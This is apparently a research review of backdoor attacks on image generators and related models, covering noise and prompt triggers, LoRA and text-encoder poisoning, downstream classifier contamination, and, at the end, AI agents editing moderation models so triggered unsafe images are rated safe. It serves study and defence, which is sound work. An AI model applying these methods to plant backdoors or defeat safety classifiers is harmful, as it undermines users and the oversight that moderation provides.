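Clipping did much worse in the new tests. With UniPC, the grey box and the hat, the triggered images still had an SSIM of 0.99 after clipping. Clipping also badly degraded ordinary images, which had an FID of 109, and it raised even a clean model's FID from 11 to 185. Chou and colleagues say they clipped the noisy image at every step, whereas the original method clipped the estimate of the finished picture. That difference may account for some of the damage to ordinary images, so the results do not rule out that a gentler form of clipping could work with fast samplers.

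### Flow models

Flow models are an easier target for this kind of attack. In rectified flow, the version that Qi and Xu attacked, each straight path between noise and an image follows this formula:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_T

The path runs from the image x_0 at t = 0 to the noise x_T at t = 1. The network learns the velocity along the path, x_T − x_0. If a pixel is 0.6 in the image and −0.5 in the noise, its value halfway along the path is 0.05 and its velocity is −1.1. To generate an image, the sampler starts at the noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards in small steps.

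To add a backdoor, TrojFlow trains the network on a second set of paths from triggered noise to the target. A straight path can join any two points, so this needs no special forward process or correction for r. The sampler also stays the same, and because it is already deterministic, the mismatch that made BadDiffusion fail does not arise.

On CIFAR-10, with horses as the target and a Hello Kitty image blended into the noise as the trigger, a classifier recognised 94.1% of the triggered images as horses, compared with 99.1% of real horse photographs. The quality of ordinary images fell slightly, with FID rising from 4.19 to 4.66. The attack passed 93% after 30,000 training steps, while TrojDiff reached 90.1% after 100,000. Qi and Xu took the TrojDiff figures from its original paper, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the difference is large enough to support their view that flow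 models are easier to backdoor.

This matters because newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 use flow-based training. Still, Qi and Xu measured success only on 32 × 32-pixel images and showed only example pictures for 64 × 64-pixel faces. Their results support the principle but are little evidence of how well a noise trigger would work in a large text-to-image model.

### Invisible triggers

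Stop-sign and Hello Kitty triggers leave a pattern in the noise that a person or a statistical test might find. An attacker can instead learn a faint trigger. Aiken and colleagues describe a method that limits how far the trigger may change any single input value, then trains the trigger and the diffusion model together until the faint pattern reliably produces the target.

Qi and Xu used ordinary random noise as the trigger. They drew ten samples from the same bell curve that supplies normal starting noise, and trained the model to link each one to its own target, either Mickey Mouse or one of nine Pokémon. The samples don't look unusual, because any of them could have been drawn by chance in normal use. But a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 noise values, so the chance of drawing anything close to the same sample again is negligible.

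These triggers reproduced their targets less exactly than VillanDiffusion did, with an average error of 0.024 for one trigger and 0.044 for ten. Slightly altered versions of a trigger also sometimes produced the target or a visibly damaged image, until Qi and Xu added training that linked noise close to the trigger to normal pictures.

Making a trigger invisible in pure starting noise mainly helps an attacker evade automated checks, because people rarely look at the noise and could not judge it if they did. A faint trigger is more useful when the input is a photograph that somebody will see.

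### Who controls the noise?

Making a trigger invisible makes it harder to detect, but doesn't help an attacker deliver it. Aiken and colleagues object that an attacker cannot normally reach the noise on a victim's machine, and this applies to an invisible trigger as much as to a visible one such as a stop sign.

Some of these attacks assume that the attacker also controls the sampling code. Qi and Xu state this assumption explicitly. Their attacker supplies the code along with the model and can change the starting noise. TrojDiff's altered sampler requires similar access. But an attacker whose code runs on the victim's computer could replace the finished picture or steal the victim's files. The backdoored weights would then add little except concealment, because a reviewer might overlook a small change to the noise more easily than a stored copy of a harmful image. Such an attack combines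 a backdoor with malicious code, and a careful code review could stop it.

The person who supplies the noise might also want the target. Chou and colleagues point out that a backdoor can serve as a watermark. A developer who suspected someone of copying a model could feed the trigger to the suspected copy and see whether the target appeared. Using a backdoor this way avoids the objection, but it isn't an attack on the model's users.

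Image editing gives the attacker a more realistic way to deliver the trigger. In inpainting, the model repairs or replaces part of a picture that the user supplies, and that picture can contain the trigger. BadDiffusion included this route in its threat model. Chou and colleagues damaged CIFAR-10 images by adding noise, drawing lines through them or cutting out a box. Their backdoored model repaired ordinary images but produced the target when the stop sign was present.

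VillanDiffusion gave similar results with fast samplers. With the UniPC sampler and a 20% poison rate, the SSIM between the model's output and the target was about 0.99 when the triggered image had added noise or missing lines, and between 0.88 and 0.92 when it had a missing box. When the trigger was absent, the backdoored model's repairs were slightly closer to the original images than a clean model's.

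An attacker could use this route against a service that edits pictures from the public, or leave a triggered picture where someone is likely to find and edit it. The victim would not need to type anything unusual or change any settings. But a stop sign pasted onto a photograph is easy to see, and the experiments used tiny images and models that take no prompt. The experiments show that a picture can carry the trigger, but the trigger might not survive the resizing, compression and added noise of a modern editing program.

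Other attacks do not need chosen noise. DevilDiffusion, an earlier attack by Aiken and colleagues, relies on starting noise that happens to resemble the trigger. This is plausible only if the trigger is small. The average of the 16 noise values in a 4 × 4 patch typically differs from zero by 0.25, so a shift of 0.5 is only twice the usual variation, and about one random draw in 44 would reach it. For an 8 × 8 patch, the figure is about one in 30,000. Real models do not apply such a sharp cut-off, but smaller triggers are still easier to activate by chance. In tests of TEMPO-Diffusion on traffic signs, ordinary noise activated the backdoor in about 15% of images when the trigger was 4 × 4, compared with about 1% when it was 8 × 8.

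This largely answers the objection about control, because the victim's own software supplies the trigger. However, the attacker can no longer choose when the backdoor activates or who receives the result. Testers are also more likely to notice a backdoor if its trigger is small and appears often, particularly if the target is conspicuous. Such a backdoor would be a poor way to attack a particular user, but it could contaminate a large collection of generated images without further action by the attacker.

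## Backdoors triggered through the prompt

Prompt triggers are easier to deliver than noise triggers because a user can type or paste one without knowing it. An attacker could also publish a tool that suggests better wording and slips the trigger into people's prompts.

An attacker can hide the backdoor in the text encoder, in the cross-attention layers or other parts of the denoiser, or in a LoRA adapter that alters several of these at once. The choice affects how much data and compute the attacker needs, and how much of the user's request the model still follows when the trigger is present.

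### The text encoder

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of their triggers was the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks the same as the Latin "o" but has a different character code. When they put it into a prompt about a boat on a lake, the model produced pictures of the singer Rick Astley. Emojis and whole words also worked as triggers.

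The attacker starts with two copies of the clean encoder, leaves one unchanged and trains the other to minimise this quantity:

L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor

L_utility measures the distance between the two copies' embeddings of the same ordinary prompt. L_backdoor compares the trained copy's embedding of a triggered prompt with the clean copy's embedding of the attacker's target text, and β sets the balance between the two terms. After training, a triggered prompt about a boat has nearly the same embedding as a request for Rick Astley, so the denoiser receives the wrong description even though it is still clean.

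This version of the attack replaces the whole request. In another version, the clean copy's text is the original prompt with one word replaced by an attribute such as "black and white", so the rest of the scene should stay as the user described it.

The attacker needs a copy of the encoder and a collection of English sentences, but no images and no knowledge of the system that will run the encoder. Adding one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a V100 graphics processor. Many programs use the same CLIP encoder, so the backdoor can affect more than image generation. Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 backdoors into an image-search program and ran one query 32 times, changing only the trigger character. The searches returned pictures close to the attacker's target descriptions.

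Ordinary prompts gave almost the same pictures as before, and the encoder lost little accuracy on a standard image-recognition test even with many backdoors. Triggered prompts gave less predictable results. Parts of the original request sometimes remained in the picture until the team replaced more than one letter, and the attribute version sometimes failed to change celebrities' appearance.

A common word can also be the trigger. Struppek and colleagues linked the word "male" to extra attributes, which then appeared whenever a prompt contained the word. A user might mistake this for ordinary bias in the model. They also used the technique for protection, mapping words associated with nudity to an empty string so that the encoder ignored them. But a prompt about taking a shower could still produce a nude image without using any of those words.

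### The denoiser

In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) presented BadT2I, an attack that trains the U-Net and leaves the text encoder unchanged. Although the title mentions only data poisoning, the attacker must control the training process as well as the data.

To turn dogs into cats, the attacker takes a picture of a cat and changes "cat" to "dog" in its caption, then adds the trigger. A clean copy of the U-Net, which stays fixed, receives the same noisy picture with the true caption. Training reduces the difference between their noise predictions:

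‖ε_θ(x_t, t, trigger + "dog") − ε_clean(x_t, t, "cat")‖²

A similar term keeps the altered U-Net close to the clean one on pictures of dogs with their ordinary captions, so the model learns to treat "dog" as "cat" only when the prompt also contains the trigger. The main trigger was a zero-width space, which people can't see but the text encoder still processes.

The model learned more than to swap one word for another, since a triggered prompt for a puppy produced a kitten even though "puppy" had not appeared in the backdoor training. In the attention maps, the trigger's influence concentrated on the animal's nose, whiskers and ears, where cats and dogs differ most.

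| Target | Attack success rate in Zhai and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|
| A patch in the corner of the image | 88.5% to 98.8% |
| A bicycle instead of a motorbike | 73.0% |
| A cat instead of a dog | 65.8% |
| An added style, such as watercolour | 60.1% to 75.7% |

Patches were the easiest target and the one the model learned fastest. Ordinary image quality barely changed, with an FID between 12.75 and 13.44 for the backdoored models and 12.97 for the clean one.

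The object attack used 500 captioned pictures, 250 of each object. The patch attack took less than two hours on four A100 data-centre graphics processors, and the object and style attacks needed four times as many training steps. These attacks require more computation than the text encoder attack, but far less than training a text-to-image model from scratch.

Zhai and colleagues used a phrase made of common words, "I love diffusion", as a trigger. At first, the patch also appeared when a prompt contained only part of the phrase. They corrected this with further training on incomplete and misplaced phrases, after which only the full phrase at the start of a prompt activated the backdoor. Such a narrow trigger is harder for a tester to find by accident.

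The patch backdoor also survived 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, so a hobbyist's adapted copy of the model could still contain it.

### Personalisation from a few images

Personalisation normally uses a few labelled photographs to teach a model to draw a particular subject, such as the user's own dog. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, gave the photographs the wrong label. For example, they trained a model on pictures of a chow chow with the phrase "beautiful car". A user who later asked for a beautiful car received a picture of that dog.

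Huang and colleagues needed only four to six images of the target. Their method can also reproduce one particular subject, whereas BadT2I replaces a dog with a generic cat. They point out that a specific politician would be a more harmful target than an unspecified person.

The side effects depend on the personalisation method. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the text encoder's dictionary and learns an embedding for it, without changing the denoiser. DreamBooth uses existing words and trains the denoiser to give them a new meaning. With two triggers and five targets, success rates were 99% to 100% for Textual Inversion and 44% to 100% for DreamBooth.

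DreamBooth backdoors also made the models much worse at following ordinary prompts. When these models were given a plain request for a backpack, an image classifier recognised one in only 9% of their pictures on average, compared with 98% for the clean model. The Textual Inversion models scored 99%, because the new embedding has no effect unless the trigger is in the prompt.

Textual Inversion can still produce odd results if the trigger is a single made-up word. Huang and colleagues taught a model to associate such a word with a particular drinks can, and combining the word with "car" then produced cars with the can's texture. Two-word triggers avoided this problem.

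A defender can look for the added dictionary entry. Huang and colleagues doubted this would help much, because a dictionary has tens of thousands of entries and the victim does not know which are new. But if the original encoder is public, as CLIP is, a defender can compare the two dictionaries and test only the additions. Legitimate personalised models also have added entries, so finding one justifies testing the model but does not prove an attack.

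### Direct edits to cross-attention

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, edited the matrices that turn the prompt's embeddings into keys and values, the K and V of cross-attention. If W is one of these matrices, c_trigger is the trigger's embedding and c_target is the target's, the attack looks for a new matrix W* that minimises:

‖W* · c_trigger − W · c_target‖² + λ · ‖W* − W‖²

The first term makes the trigger produce the keys and values that the target produced in the clean model. The second keeps the new matrix close to the old one, and λ sets the balance between the two. A formula gives the best W* directly, so the attacker needs no pictures, captions or training.

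Such an edit also affects other words, in proportion to how much their embeddings overlap with the trigger's. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "beautiful cat" at (1, 0), "cat" at (0.8, 0.6) and "boat" at (0, 1). The overlap between "beautiful cat" and "cat" is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. An edit that turned "beautiful cat" into a gun would therefore shift "cat" by 80% as much, and "boat" not at all. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues added a list of protected words, such as "beautiful" and "cat", whose keys and values should stay the same.

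The attacker needs the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open. EvilEdit took less than a second on a consumer graphics card and changed 2.2% of the parameters. Wang and colleagues report success rates of up to 100%, and up to 90% after 1,500 steps of later fine-tuning. The attack itself requires no fine-tuning. Some other attacks do, and *STEDiff*, a 2026 paper on making backdoor attacks more efficient, describes such attacks as typically needing substantial time and memory for it.

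### How much of the prompt survives

Lin and colleagues compared three of these attacks on the dog-to-cat task in their benchmark, BackdoorDM, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. GPT-4o judged each attack's success rate (ASR) and how much of the rest of the prompt still appeared in the image (PSR).

| Attack | Part of the model changed | ASR | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | 96.8% | 5.5% |
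| BadT2I | Denoiser | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention | 61.1% | 85.3% |

The Rickrolling result is expected because the attack replaces the embedding of the entire prompt. If a user asks for a black dog on a beach, the denoiser may receive only the description of a cat, with no information about the beach. BadT2I and EvilEdit change the meaning of one concept and leave most of the other words alone. The image is then more likely to keep the beach, but the original meaning of "dog" can also remain and prevent the cat from replacing it.

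A high PSR can result from a backdoor that often fails to activate, rather than from a subtle attack. When the backdoor fails, the model makes an ordinary picture of a dog and depicts the rest of the prompt as usual. A clean model would therefore have a high PSR and an ASR close to zero. Part of BadT2I's PSR probably comes from the roughly 60% of images in which it did not produce a cat.

The trade-off isn't strict, since EvilEdit did better than BadT2I on both measures. EvilEdit also needed only about 17 seconds and no data in this comparison. That is longer than the one second reported in its own paper, but the difference hardly matters to an attacker.

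Which attack is more dangerous depends on the attacker's aim. The Rickrolling attack would be effective for shocking users with an offensive picture, because the picture does not need to match the rest of the prompt. EvilEdit fails more often, but it would be better for replacing one company's product with another's, since the rest of the scene has to look right.

### A separate LoRA adapter

All the attacks described so far require the victim to download an altered model, or at least an altered text encoder. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the backdoor in an adapter instead, so the victim can keep using a clean base model. With their method, MasqLoRA, an adapter for drawing cars worked normally for "a photo of a car" but produced a cat, a dog or a plane for "a photo of a cool car".

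The attacker needs the public base model and a small set of captioned pictures, some ordinary and some poisoned. The adapter changes how both the text encoder and the denoiser behave. Lyu and colleagues say that people who share adapters commonly train both parts. This weakens the Rickrolling paper's assumption that most users would leave the text encoder unchanged, which was its reason for not testing whether its backdoors survive further training.

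MasqLoRA succeeded in 99.8% of triggered images on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 5.4% for an adapter that Lyu and colleagues simply trained on poisoned data. The results on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, were almost the same, at 99.6% and 4.9%.

Their explanation is that "car" and "cool car" have similar embeddings but must produce completely different pictures. An adapter has relatively few parameters and tends to learn changes that affect similar prompts in similar ways, so ordinary and poisoned examples pull its weights in opposite directions. Lyu and colleagues call this "semantic conflict". MasqLoRA adds a training goal that moves the trigger's embedding away from the car's and towards the target's, so the denoiser receives clearly different inputs. It also weights the poisoned examples more heavily in the noisy early steps of generation, when the overall layout takes shape.

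Good evidence supports this explanation. The success rate was low when Lyu and colleagues removed the goal of moving the embedding, and rose sharply as they strengthened it. Some of the improvement on Stable Diffusion 1.5 could have come from the MasqLoRA adapter's larger size, since it had 28 million parameters and the plainly poisoned one had 15 million. But on Stable Diffusion XL the two adapters were proportionally closer in size, at 210 million and 180 million parameters, and the gap in success rates was just as wide.

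When the embedding was moved too forcefully, plain requests for a car also began to produce cats. At the setting Lyu and colleagues chose, ordinary pictures scored 31.4 on CLIP's measure of how well a picture fits its prompt, close to the 32.4 for a clean adapter.

Many people use several adapters at once, so Lyu and colleagues also tested combinations of backdoored ones. With four object adapters attached, the attack's success rate was still 91.6%, but the score for how well pictures matched ordinary prompts fell to 27.3. A user might notice that decline but could easily mistake it for the usual result of combining too many adapters.

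They also hid backdoors in adapters for artistic styles, such as pixel art and oil painting. The trigger was the phrase "high-quality", and the targets included violent and sexual images. The success rate was between 75% and 88%, depending on the style and the kind of image. Many users add such a phrase to their prompts without thinking, so they would activate the backdoor themselves. This also means the adapter's first few users would probably discover that something was wrong.

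### When the attacker controls only the data

In all these attacks, the attacker controls training or edits the weights. The available results are much weaker for outsiders, who can only plant examples in someone else's data.

The data-only attack in Lin and colleagues' benchmark only had to add a patch to the picture, and its success rate was 34.1%. This result cannot be compared directly with those for turning a dog into a cat. However, patches were the easiest target in Zhai and colleagues' experiments, so the low rate suggests that data-only attacks may also do poorly on harder targets.

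Zhai and colleagues also compared BadT2I with plain training on poisoned data, which reproduced the patch less accurately and produced lower-quality ordinary images at every setting they compared. The failure of Lyu and colleagues' plainly poisoned adapter is more striking, because 30% of its training examples were poisoned. An outsider could rarely alter that much of someone else's data.

Personalisation shows a similar pattern on a very small scale. Huang and colleagues trained models on six pictures, some showing the target dog and the rest showing the object named in the label. With Textual Inversion, two pictures of the dog gave a success rate of 1% or 2%, three gave 49% for one trigger and 75% for another, and all six gave 100%. Slipping one or two misleading pictures into a hobbyist's collection would probably achieve nothing.

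Outsiders are therefore a smaller threat than people who publish altered models, but a backdoor that works a third of the time could still affect many people if its trigger were a popular phrase. These experiments also adapted existing models, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a developer trained a new base model on poisoned web data.

### Why success rates differ between papers

The same attack can have very different success rates in different papers:

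| Attack | In its own paper | In Lin and colleagues' tests | In Lyu and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 65.8% | 40.3% | 75.2% |
| EvilEdit | Up to 100% | 61.1% | 98.3% |
| Personalisation | 99.3% | – | 82.5% |

EvilEdit's rates of 61.1% and 98.3% come from different tasks. Lin and colleagues replaced a dog with a cat, while Lyu and colleagues replaced a car with a cat, a dog or a plane. A judge can easily tell a car from a cat because they share almost no features, but an animal that is partly dog and partly cat is harder to classify.

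The prompts also differed. Lyu and colleagues used one short sentence, "a photo of a cool car", for every triggered image. Lin and colleagues used longer and more realistic prompts, in which other words can weaken the trigger's effect on the picture. Many users write long prompts, so the lower figure may be closer to what an attacker would achieve in practice.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on which model is used as the judge. Lyu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o. In Lin and colleagues' tests, changing only the judge changed EvilEdit's success rate by 24 percentage points.

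A label such as "personalisation" can cover different attacks. Huang and colleagues' figure of 99.3% is for Textual Inversion, but Lyu and colleagues list the personalisation attack in their comparison as changing all 860 million parameters in the denoiser, which suggests they tested something closer to DreamBooth.

Some comparisons reuse published results instead of running a new test. Huang and colleagues give BadT2I a success rate of 69.4%, exactly the average of the two object results in Zhai and colleagues' paper (65.8% and 73.0%). Huang and colleagues apparently compared their own result with this published one, which was for different objects and used a different judge. Textual Inversion may well be the stronger attack, but its advantage of 30 percentage points is therefore unreliable.

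Rankings within one set of tests are more useful than the percentages. EvilEdit did better than BadT2I in Lin and colleagues' tests and in Lyu and colleagues', even though the two used different tasks and judges. MasqLoRA's lead over EvilEdit, 99.8% against 98.3%, is much less informative because it comes from a single task on which both attacks almost always succeeded. Lyu and colleagues also did not measure how much of a longer prompt the images would still reflect.

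### Triggers in both text and image

Image-editing models take a picture and a written instruction, so an attacker could put a trigger in each. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, tested whether the two triggers would strengthen each other. They used InstructPix2Pix, an editing model based on Stable Diffusion, and three pairs of triggers, such as a white box in the picture and the made-up word "mignneko" in the text.

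To measure each trigger's contribution, they ran the model with no trigger, with each trigger alone and with both. For each case, they calculated a score v, which is the output's similarity to the attacker's target minus its similarity to the normal result. They then divided the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. The image trigger's share is:

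½ · [v(image) − v(none)] + ½ · [v(both) − v(text)]

The image trigger's share is the average of what it adds to v on its own and what it adds when the text trigger is already present. Suppose v is −0.50 with no trigger, −0.49 with the image trigger, 0.46 with the text trigger and 0.46 with both. The image trigger's share is then ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0 = 0.005, and the text trigger's share is ½ × 0.96 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.955.

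The real results were often this one-sided. Across the three pairs and several ways of poisoning the data, the text trigger's share was between 0.74 and 1.00, while the image trigger's was between 0.004 and 0.14. The triggers' combined effect never exceeded the sum of their separate effects. Wang, Dai and colleagues call this "backdoor modality collapse", because a backdoor meant to use two kinds of input relies almost entirely on one.

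The image triggers could work on their own. When the team trained models with only an image trigger, the success rate was between 61% and 78%, compared with 99.6% for each text trigger alone. The model seems to make little use of the image trigger when an easier signal is available. Wang, Dai and colleagues suggest that the text trigger gives a stronger and more consistent signal during training, but they did not test this directly.

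The result also held when every poisoned example contained both triggers. The training data contained no examples in which the text trigger appeared alone and the output stayed normal, so the model did not learn to require the image trigger as well. An attacker would therefore need to control only the text, although the backdoor would be easier to activate by accident than one that needed both triggers. A defender who tested only suspicious pictures could miss it.

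The experiments covered one editing model and one collection of celebrity faces. For ordinary examples, the model learned to reproduce the input picture, which is simpler than the editing a real service would perform. The text trigger may be less dominant in models that learn to attend more closely to details of the picture.

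## Damage to systems that rely on a backdoored model

A backdoored generator can do harm even if nobody looks closely at its pictures, because a company might train a classifier on them or build an image-recognition system on the features the generator has learned. Other models in the same pipeline, such as one that screens images for violence, can have backdoors of their own. Researchers have demonstrated all of these problems in experiments, several of which used models that anyone can download, but none of their studies describes a victim outside the laboratory.

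### Classifiers trained on generated pictures

Developers with too few photographs to train a classifier sometimes add generated images. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an attacker supplies the image generator. The attacker chooses a class, such as golf balls, and trains the generator on golf-ball pictures that contain a faint pattern. The victim downloads the generator and requests pictures of every class. The pictures match their labels, but those of golf balls contain the pattern, and a classifier trained on them learns to treat it as evidence of a golf ball. If the attacker later adds the pattern to a picture of a dog, the classifier may label that picture a golf ball.

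The pattern triggers the classifier, while the generator responds to an ordinary request for golf balls. The attacker therefore needs a way to show the trained classifier pictures containing the pattern, but doesn't need to control the generator's starting noise.

Lu and colleagues mixed real and generated pictures in equal numbers. In their CIFAR-10 tests, one of the ten classes carried the pattern, so marked pictures made up a tenth of the generated half, or 5% of the training set. The table compares this attack with the older method of putting the same share of marked pictures directly into the victim's real data. The last column shows the results when the attacker marked only half of the chosen class while training the generator.

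| Pattern | ASR, marks in real data | ASR, marks from the generator | ASR, generator trained with half the class marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 63.5% |

SIG covers the picture with faint stripes, which the generator reproduced well. Narcissus and COMBAT depend on finer detail, and the generator lost some of it.

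A victim who tested accuracy would have seen a reason to keep using the backdoored generator. A classifier trained only on real photographs was right 93.8% of the time. Adding pictures from a backdoored generator raised this to between 94.2% and 94.4%, almost as much as adding pictures from a clean one (94.5%). Accuracy rose more on ImageNet-10, a set of ten classes of bigger photographs, from 82.4% to about 85%. The attack worked less often there, succeeding 67% of the time with the stripes and 52% with a modified version of COMBAT.

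People with the fewest real photographs gain the most from a generator and have the least real data to dilute its effects. In one test, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on five real photographs and 800 generated images per class. The generated images improved its ordinary accuracy by more than 10%, but the backdoor still transferred to the classifier.

The generators in the table were trained from scratch, which can take hundreds of GPU-hours for larger pictures. An attacker would probably prefer to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, which takes about an hour, but simply fine-tuning version 1.5 on marked pictures gave a success rate of only 2.5%. The model's earlier training makes small new details hard to learn, its autoencoder blurs them, and the denoising steps tend to remove a faint pattern as if it were noise.

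Lu and colleagues raised the success rate to 46.5% by making the pattern smoother and adding new training goals. One of these goals kept the pattern out of the other classes. Without it, the rate was 0.2%, because a classifier can't use a pattern that appears in every class to tell the classes apart. The stripes again did better than COMBAT, at 63.7%.

These results probably understate how much fine-tuning weakens the attack, because the attacker's test pictures contained a stronger pattern than the one the generator had learned. For COMBAT, the pattern was two and a half times as strong. The tests of generators trained from scratch used equal strengths.

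### Classifiers for traffic signs

Aiken and colleagues tested the same chain on traffic signs. Because TEMPO-Diffusion relies on chance activation, only some pictures of the chosen class carry the attacker's mark, an 8 × 8 pixel magenta square. The attacker later adds the same square to a picture to change the classifier's answer.

The team tried three versions of the attack, which return different pictures when the backdoor activates:

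- **Same class:** the picture that the victim requested, with the square added.
- **Any class:** a picture from any class, with the square, under the label that the victim requested.
- **One other class:** a picture from one particular wrong class, with the square.

The researchers used CIFAR-10, the GTSRB collection of German traffic signs, and CALISA, their own new collection of 40 kinds of Canadian and US signs. The table shows the success rates against the finished classifiers. The "fast" sampler is DDIM.

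| Pictures | Version | ASR, original sampler | ASR, fast sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Same class | 96.5% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any class | 95.0% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | One other class | 90.6% | 69.7% |
| German signs | Same class | 28.4% | 17.6% |
| German signs | Any class | 98.5% | 79.0% |
| German signs | One other class | 80.3% | 98.5% |
| CALISA | Same class | 64.4% | 28.6% |
| CALISA | Any class | 86.9% | 96.5% |
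| CALISA | One other class | 100.0% | 53.8% |

Classifiers trained on clean data gave the attacker's answer for at most 12% of the marked pictures. On ordinary pictures of signs, the backdoored classifiers were at most about two percentage points less accurate than the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the largest loss was almost five points.

The "same class" version would be the hardest to notice because every picture matches its label, but it was the weakest on signs. A classifier can recognise the sign from its shape and symbols, so it has less need to learn the square.

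Despite the 100% result, Aiken and colleagues concluded that the "one other class" version isn't yet suitable for a precise attack. They wanted the square to affect only one class of picture, but it also changed the classifier's answers for others. An attacker could still use the square to make a classifier misread signs in general.

The attack needed very few marked pictures. In the test where it succeeded 100% of the time, the square appeared in 2.7% of the pictures generated for the chosen class. With 1,000 pictures for each of 40 classes, that would be about 27 marked pictures in 40,000. The fast sampler produced the square slightly more often, in 3.9% of pictures, but the attack succeeded only about half as often. The number of marked pictures is therefore a poor guide to the damage, and any single success rate in the table might change considerably if someone repeated the training.

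A reviewer who happened to open one of those 27 pictures would easily spot the magenta square. Aiken and colleagues chose the colour so that a program could count the squares, and they expect real attackers to use subtler marks. Data-Chain Backdoor suggests a limit to how subtle the marks can be, since fine patterns lost much of their effect when they passed through the generator. Both studies added their marks digitally, whereas a sticker on a real road sign would look different depending on distance, angle and lighting.

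### Ordinary prompts close to the target

A backdoor in a text encoder can also affect people who never use the trigger. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, used the Rickrolling attack to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce black-and-white pictures when the prompt contained a trigger. Without the trigger, the backdoored model became worse at producing black-and-white pictures. When they prompted it for "a black and white photo of a cat", it produced a colour picture.

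To find out how far the problem extended, they wrote 120 prompts that asked for a black-and-white picture in various words and 120 similar prompts with neutral words such as "photo". For each prompt x, they measured how far the backdoor had moved its embedding:

drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_backdoored(x))

Here f is the encoder's embedding of the prompt. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a drift of 0 means the direction did not change. The average drift was 9.4 times as large for the black-and-white prompts as for the neutral ones. With a backdoor for blurry pictures, prompts about blur drifted 3.2 times as much as neutral prompts.

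The pictures also matched their prompts less well, which Chen and Zhu measured using a clean copy of CLIP. Scores fell significantly more for black-and-white prompts than for neutral ones (p < 0.001), and scores for the worst-affected prompts fell by about 0.10, or a third of a typical score.

A backdoor that targeted dogs did much less damage. Prompts about puppies and particular breeds drifted 1.5 times as much as unrelated prompts, and their pictures showed no significant loss of quality (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu's figures hardly support their claim that this average hides "severe, targeted failures" among the worst cases. The score at the bottom 5% mark fell by 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for unrelated prompts, and at the bottom 1% the unrelated prompts did very slightly worse.

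Their explanation is that the attack's two goals conflict near the target. The target itself barely moves, but the space around it has to stretch to make room for the triggered prompts. For a prompt at a small distance δ from the target x_0, the change in its embedding is approximately:

Δf(x_0 + δ) ≈ Δf(x_0) + J · δ

J describes how quickly the change grows with distance from the target, and it differs by direction. Suppose the target moves by 0.01, and J is 0.5 in one direction and 0.02 in another. A prompt 0.2 away in the first direction would move by 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.11, while a prompt 0.2 away in the second would move by 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.014. In the measurements, the changes near a targeted style were larger and concentrated in a few directions. Some requests for black-and-white pictures can therefore fail badly while others still work.

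Ordinary tests miss this because they average over many subjects. If one test prompt in 100 asks for a black-and-white picture and each of those pictures scores 0.10 lower, the overall average falls by 0.001. The usual claim that a backdoored model behaves normally without its trigger therefore holds on average but can be false for requests close to the target. A photographer who often works in black and white might find such a model unreliable, but would probably blame the prompt or the model's general quality.

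The damage also depends on how the attacker changed the encoder. Chen and Zhu found almost no damage after a Textual Inversion backdoor, which leaves the encoder's existing weights unchanged, and Huang and colleagues' results agree. The study did not cover backdoors in the denoiser, which may behave differently.

### Systems built on learned features

Some developers use a diffusion model to analyse pictures instead of making them. The network has to learn about shapes and objects to remove noise well, so its internal activity while it processes a picture can serve as a description of that picture. Developers can use these descriptions, called features, to train a classifier with fewer labelled examples.

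*BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a backdoor into this internal description. The attack gives any picture with a small trigger patch nearly the same features as a target image the attacker chose. A classifier that relies on those features then tends to treat the picture as the target, even though the classifier's own developer trained it correctly on clean data.

The attack succeeded in 87% to 95% of cases across five combinations of training data and later task. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within 1.5 percentage points of a clean model's. BadEncoder, an older attack on feature extractors, succeeded in 74% to 87% of cases in the same tests.

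A company may build several classifiers on one set of features, so a single backdoor could affect them all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. The backdoor carried over from models they had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to a task with celebrity faces and two tasks with small everyday photographs. The attacker did not need to see the data for any of these tasks.

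The study's main weakness is that the researchers attacked a type of model they had designed in the same paper. The results show that learned features can carry a backdoor, but provide little evidence about how easily someone could backdoor the features of Stable Diffusion or another widely used generator.

### Moderation and document-reading models

Many services check images with a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written instruction and answers in text. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to put backdoors into five such open models. Three of them, LlavaGuard, QwenGuard and ShieldGemma 2, judge whether an image is safe. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 and edited the weights directly, without training the target models.

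When the trigger was present, the altered moderation models rated 93% to 100% of unsafe pictures as safe. The trigger changed each pixel's brightness by no more than 4 levels out of 255, a change people cannot see. Performance on ordinary pictures changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The backdoor also worked at least 95% of the time under written safety policies that the agents had not seen.

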